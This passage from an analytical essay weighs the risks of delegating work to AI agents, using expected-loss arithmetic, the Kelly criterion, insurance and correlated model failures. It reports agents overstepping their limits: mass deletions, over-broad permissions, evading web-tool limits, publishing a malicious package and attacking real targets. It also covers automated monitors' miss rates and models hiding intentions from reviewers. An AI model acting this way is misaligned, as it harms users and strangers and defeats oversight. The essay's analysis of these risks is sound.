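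OpenAI says it has worked to understand and correct its models' behaviour since the break-in, and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. That reply raises a difficulty with suing one company at a time, though it doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. In the two-firm game, charging both firms an extra $35,000 for going fast would make both careful. If only one firm faced the charge, it would be careful and make $60,000, while its rival would go fast and make $130,000.

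A regulator that controls a permit can act sooner. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but a week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

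After a near miss, California withdrew the permission involved without ending the service, much as a careful user might narrow an agent's access after a failure. The state could do this because driverless cars need its permission to operate. But a software firm generally needs no permit to give an agent access to its customers' records, so a regulator has no comparable permit to withdraw.

### Benefits to other people

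Delegation can also benefit people who had no say in it, and a fair calculation has to include those benefits. In the opening example, if the firm's use of agents also brought other people $25,000 a year in benefits they didn't pay for, society would be $5,000 better off instead of $20,000 worse off. Only unpaid benefits should be added, because the firm's own gain already includes whatever customers pay for better software.

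Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Fortune reports. Some of the people spared were presumably pedestrians and people in other cars, who benefited from someone else's decision to delegate. Stopping Waymo after any failure could therefore hurt more outsiders than it protected, if its passengers went back to human drivers.

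The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis, and an average over all those miles doesn't show how well the cars handle a closed freeway. California could therefore be right to restrict freeway driving even if the service prevents injuries overall.

Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but few users of other agents can make a similar comparison yet. For software agents, someone would have to count the jobs done and measure the harm to people outside the firm, then collect the same numbers for engineers working without agents. Until then, both firms that say their customers are safer with an agent than with an employee and critics who say the opposite are guessing.

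## Whether tolerated losses grow with autonomy

A firm may be right to accept an occasional loss from an agent that does 200 small jobs, but wrong to accept the same odds once agents work overnight on its live systems. Tolerating losses may become more dangerous as agents gain autonomy, because they take more actions per task, each action can affect more of what the user owns, and people check fewer of them. Many users run the same few models, so their agents may fail together. Serious failures may also be too rare, or discovered too late, for users to learn from them in time.

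The first three of these claims fit into one formula. If a firm's agents take n actions a year, e is the chance that an action is a destructive mistake, m is the share of mistakes that get past every check, and L is the average cost of one that does, the expected loss is

n × e × m × L.

More autonomy raises n and usually L. The expected loss still falls if e and m shrink faster than n and L grow. The formula leaves out shared failures because they affect how large the loss can be on the worst day, and late feedback because it affects how long a wrong estimate goes uncorrected.

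### More actions

If a firm's agents take 250,000 actions a year (1,000 on each of 250 working days) and one action in 100,000 is a destructive mistake that no check stops, the firm should expect 2.5 such mistakes a year. Its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^250,000, or 92%.

To keep the expected loss from rising, the error rate has to fall as fast as actions grow, and faster if each mistake also costs more:

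| Growth in yearly actions | Required fall in the error rate | Required fall if each mistake also costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 4 times | 75% | 87.5% |
| 10 times | 90% | 95% |

A firm that wants at most a 10% chance of any destructive mistake in a year needs a much better agent. If the agent takes 250,000 actions a year, its rate of destructive mistakes would have to be about one in 2.4 million actions.

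Nobody seems to have published good figures on how fast the number of actions per user is growing. The longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length in the three months to January 2026, and would grow roughly tenfold in a year at that rate, but the typical run still lasted under a minute. Agents also don't always use the autonomy they have. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents ways to schedule their own work in February 2026, but the agents rarely used them and kept asking for instructions even when told to act on their own.

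More actions also get more work done. If a firm hands over twice as many jobs of the same kind, its gains and expected losses both double, so each job is as worthwhile to delegate as before. The argument therefore requires losses to grow faster than gains, which could happen if firms hand over their most suitable jobs first, or if each mistake becomes more expensive.

### More access

Greater access is the most likely reason for agents' mistakes to become more damaging. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, storage and an unrestricted command line. One researcher emailed a secret to an agent she did not own, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. It asked her to confirm, although she had no authority to approve the reset,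 then went ahead and lost access to its mail.

In a workplace, one action can have much wider effects. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, picked a role with full administrative control, which would have given the account far broader permissions than its owner intended.

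Agents can also get around limits on their access. In its October report on unintended actions, Anthropic lists cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. A list of an agent's permissions can therefore understate what it can reach.

But longer runs don't require broader access. An agent can work all night on a disposable copy of a database, so a user can raise n while keeping L low. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of public reports of agents misbehaving and found that most of the harm was limited, minor or easy to undo, because agents mainly work with code and data that have backups.

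Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible supports the same reply. For the firm with 250,000 actions a year, that is 2,000 irreversible actions, or eight per working day, few enough for one person to read carefully when they are proposed. But they are difficult to identify in advance. Crane didn't know that his domain token could delete live data, so he wouldn't have listed it for review.

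### Fewer human checks

People now check a much smaller share of what agents do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a second agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user all 720 times.

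At those ratios, the firm with 250,000 actions a year would get 72 approval requests every working day under manual approval, and about one every three days under the automated system. Cursor reports a similar change. Its reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats lead to any interruption.

Fewer human checks would increase losses if people had been catching the mistakes. But in Anthropic's test with planted commands, people let through nearly eight times as many as the automated check did, so replacing such a reviewer with the automated check would cut the miss rate, m, to about an eighth.

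The accuracy of automated checks depends on the test. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted, and 99.3% of invented prompt injections. According to Anthropic, an early version of its own check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested a later version by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on this test fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the check.

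A one-time improvement in checking can't offset growth in the number of actions for long. If actions grow fourfold every year and nothing else changes, that growth cancels out an eightfold improvement in 18 months. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that their reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

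### Ruin and the Kelly criterion

The expected loss is a poor guide when one failure can take most of what a user has. Suppose each run of an agent adds 1% to a firm's wealth with probability 0.99 and destroys 70% of it with probability 0.01. The average result is

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 70% = +0.29%,

so the expected-value rule favours every run. But the firm starts each run with whatever the last one left, so the results multiply. Long-run growth then depends on the average logarithm of the results:

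0.99 × ln(1.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.30) = −0.0022, or −0.22% per run.

The firm needs 121 successful runs to recover from one failure, and it fails about once every 100 runs. After 1,000 runs, the median firm has lost 89% of its wealth, but the average across many such firms is 18 times their starting wealth because a lucky few have made fortunes.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If a bet gains a fraction b of the stake with probability p and loses a fraction a with probability q, the Kelly criterion is to stake

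p/a − q/b

of one's wealth. In this example that is 0.99/0.70 − 0.01/0.01, or 41%. The firm could apply it by restricting the agent so that a failure costs 29% of its wealth instead of 70%, if it accepts that gains will shrink in the same proportion:

| Share of wealth exposed | Average wealth after 1,000 runs | Median wealth after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times the start | 0.11 times |
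| 41% (Kelly) | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 21% (half of Kelly) | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |

Economists have argued about this advice for decades. Its defenders point out that, over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always stakes a different share. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that everyone should therefore follow the criterion. A person who cares only about average wealth should expose everything, because the average is then 18 rather than 3.3, and a very cautious person should expose less than Kelly recommends. More recently, the physicist Ole Peters has argued that economics should focus on how one person's wealth grows over time. Critics reply that standard theory already accounts for this through people's attitudes to risk. Samuelson seems right that no formula can choose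 a person's goals, but few owners would knowingly choose a plan that leaves the typical firm with 11% of its wealth.

A more practical objection is that users don't know the failure rate. If it is 1.2% instead of 1%, the Kelly share falls from 41% to 21%, and at 2% the firm shouldn't run the agent at all. Telling 1% from 1.2% would take about 20,000 runs. Partly because of this kind of uncertainty, many gamblers and investors who use the criterion stake only half of what it recommends, which gives up some growth but does much less harm if they have underestimated the risk.

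For many users, ruin is not a serious concern. The software firm in the earlier examples saves $100 per task and loses $20,000 in a failure, with an estimated failure rate of 0.17%. Its long-run growth would be negative only if its total wealth were below about $21,000, because one failure would then take nearly all of it. With $2 million in the bank, it can safely decide based on the average gain per task. Ruin becomes a concern when an agent can reach both the live data and the backups of a company that can't operate without them.

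Growth in the number of actions matters more when a failure can close the firm. Suppose one in 50 of the firm's 2.5 destructive mistakes a year would close it. The chance of closing is then about 5% in the first year. If the number of actions doubles every year and nothing else changes, the firm has a 53% chance of closing within four years. If the error rate also halves every year, the four-year chance is 18%, but the total risk keeps rising for as long as the firm continues. To limit the total risk permanently, the error rate has to fall faster than actions grow. If it falls to a quarter of its previous level each year while actions double, the chance of ever closing is about 10%.

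### Pooling and insurance

Pooling can remove much of the problem. If two firms that each face the 1% chance of a 70% loss fail independently and split all gains and losses equally after every run, their long-run growth rises from −0.22% to +0.13% per run. With ten firms it is +0.26%, close to the average result of +0.29%. The agents fail as often as before, but a firm loses 70% of its wealth only if all the firms' agents fail in the same run.

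Insurance works in the same way. The expected loss in the example is 0.7% of wealth per run. If an insurer charges 0.84%, a fifth more than that, the firm's average gain falls by about half, to 0.15%, but its long-run growth rises to 0.15% and it no longer risks ruin.

Both arrangements depend on failures being independent. If every failure hits both firms in the pool at the same time, each loses 70% and growth returns to −0.22%. An insurer has more money than two small firms, but it may not have enough to pay thousands of customers at once.

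### When many users fail together

Compare two groups of 1,000 users, in which each user has a 0.1% chance per day of losing $20,000. In one group, failures are independent. In the other, everyone depends on one component, such as a model update, and a fault in it hits all of them on the same day:

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day, whole group | $20,000 | $20,000 |
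| Chance that anyone loses anything on a given day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Worst day in 1,000 | Probably $100,000 or $120,000 | $20 million, if the fault occurs |
| Chance of no loss at all in 1,000 days | Practically zero | 37% |

The expected loss is the same, but the worst day is nearly 200 times as bad. A shared fault may also make each loss larger. Grigorev and Crane both needed their hosting companies' help to recover their data. If 1,000 customers had needed the same help on the same day, most would have waited much longer.

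A shared fault also makes a clean record less informative. A day without trouble for 1,000 users provides 1,000 separate pieces of evidence if their failures are independent, but only one if they share a fault. A user who asks around and finds that nobody has lost anything in nearly three years may be in the 37% of cases where the shared fault has not yet occurred.

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone makes the same errors. Agent users could be in the same position, since each has good reason to pick the most reliable model and nobody is responsible for how many others pick it.

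Studies of language models find that their errors do coincide. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), different copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors on forecasting questions. With N forecasters and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters who would give an equally reliable average is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

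Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

Switching to another company's model may not help much, because models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

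*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on what researchers treat as independence. For example, suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is 66%, even though their errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

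A bigger limitation for agents is that all these models answered the same questions. Firms usually give their agents different jobs on different days, so a shared weakness may cause scattered losses. It becomes dangerous when something triggers it for everyone at once, such as a faulty update or an attack that works on every copy.

One mistake by an agent can also have many victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry after concluding that the registry was part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

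Automated checks may share weaknesses too. A gap in a company's automated check can affect all its customers, while a careless user who approves a bad command harms one project. If the check uses a model similar to the agent's, it may also miss the agent's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when a model graded other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

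But when users share a component, one repair can protect all of them. When Replit separated test data from live data, the change protected even customers who had never heard of Lemkin. If a thousand users had each built their own agent, the agents would not all fail on the same day, but each would need its own fix.

### Feedback that comes too late

More autonomy should speed up learning about common mistakes. The firm with 250,000 actions a year sees a destructive mistake about every five months, while one with a tenth as many sees one about every four years. Slow feedback is a bigger problem for the rarest disasters, shared faults, and harm to strangers.

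Anthropic's three testing incidents show how long harm to strangers can go unnoticed. The earliest dated from April 2026, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its search. The evidence had been in its logs since the spring, so most of the delay came from nobody reading them. More frequent reviews could shorten that delay, even if agents keep making the same mistakes.

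### What incident catalogues can show

The best test of the scaling argument would be whether losses are growing, but incident counts are weak evidence of this. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia. That count covers every kind of AI, and the number of people using AI has grown greatly.

To study agents and chatbots, Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026, all containing an image or a link to a chat. They used language models to narrow these down to 698 separate incidents with clear evidence of "scheming" or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction or lying to the user. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone doesn't easily explain the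 increase.

Even so, the increase doesn't show that agents became more likely to misbehave. The number of incidents in a catalogue is

amount of use × incidents per use × share that somebody reports.

If use tripled over those months and the share of incidents reported rose 1.7-fold, the catalogue would have grown 5.1-fold with no change in agents' behaviour, slightly more than it did. If use rose by half and the share reported stayed the same, agents would have become more than three times as likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use or more attention could explain the trend. OpenClaw's sudden popularity in early 2026 makes increased use a strong candidate explanation.

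The catalogue also depends on how the people who compile it classify an incident. It seems to include the deletion of Grigorev's course platform, although he had approved the command.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users intended. METR chose 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, took 24 from public documents and received two anonymously from companies. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish details more than how its agents compare with others.

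None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of what it had done, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased its record would have been much less likely to enter the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The catalogue is good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, but not of how often they happen or whether they are becoming more common.

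Calculating a failure rate requires counting the runs without failures too. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six ran the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one event than to four. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. That rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

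These rates are too different to average into a general risk. In both cases the agents' job was to break into something, which makes unauthorised access far more likely than in office work. Firms need rates for their own kind of work, measured with the same model and access that their agents have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting systems are inadequate for agents because they rely mostly on public information, which often leaves out details such as what the user asked for.

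### Falling error rates and the example of aviation

Newer models make fewer destructive mistakes in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, gives the model's failure rate on one set of tests as 0.8%, down from 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. That drop would offset a roughly 31-fold increase in the number of actions. On a harder test, in which researchers wrote the start of the agent's response for it, the rate was 18% to 25%, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. That drop would offset only about a twofold increase.

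The same digest reports that Anthropic's monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses. If each response is one action, the firm with 250,000 actions a year would see at most one every two years. Monitoring counts only the transfers it detects, but the figure suggests that very low error rates are achievable.

A better model may do more damage when it fails, because it can get further. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious package. It failed to get a phone number to open one, then found an email provider that didn't require a number. A weaker model might have given up. Newer models may also have better judgment, though. The newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

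Users also limit their losses by adapting, though they can adapt only to losses they notice and survive. Someone who takes away an agent's access after each serious failure won't keep suffering the same loss as the agent takes more actions. A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion similarly risks less money after a loss, because each stake is a share of current wealth.

Commercial aviation became safer as it grew. Airline safety researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a drop by a factor of about 39, while passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold. Multiplying the 1970 accident rate by future traffic would have predicted far more deaths than occurred.

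That improvement came from accident investigation, incident reporting and regulation rather than from passengers learning from their own flights. Independent investigators examine serious accidents using flight recorders, and pilots can report near misses with some protection from punishment. Regulators can then require a fix on every aircraft of the same type. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings. Regulators grounded the type worldwide only after the second crash.

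Software agents have parts of such a system. Companies keep detailed logs and can update every customer's software much faster than mechanics can modify a fleet of aircraft. Independent investigation is less developed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and give outside researchers access to the models and training data so they can lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

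Withdrawing a model may also be less disruptive than grounding an aircraft. The developers Hua tracked got about as much work accepted without Claude Fable 5 as they had with it. If a dangerous fault appears in one model and the alternatives don't share it, many users could stop using that model the same day with little disruption to their work.
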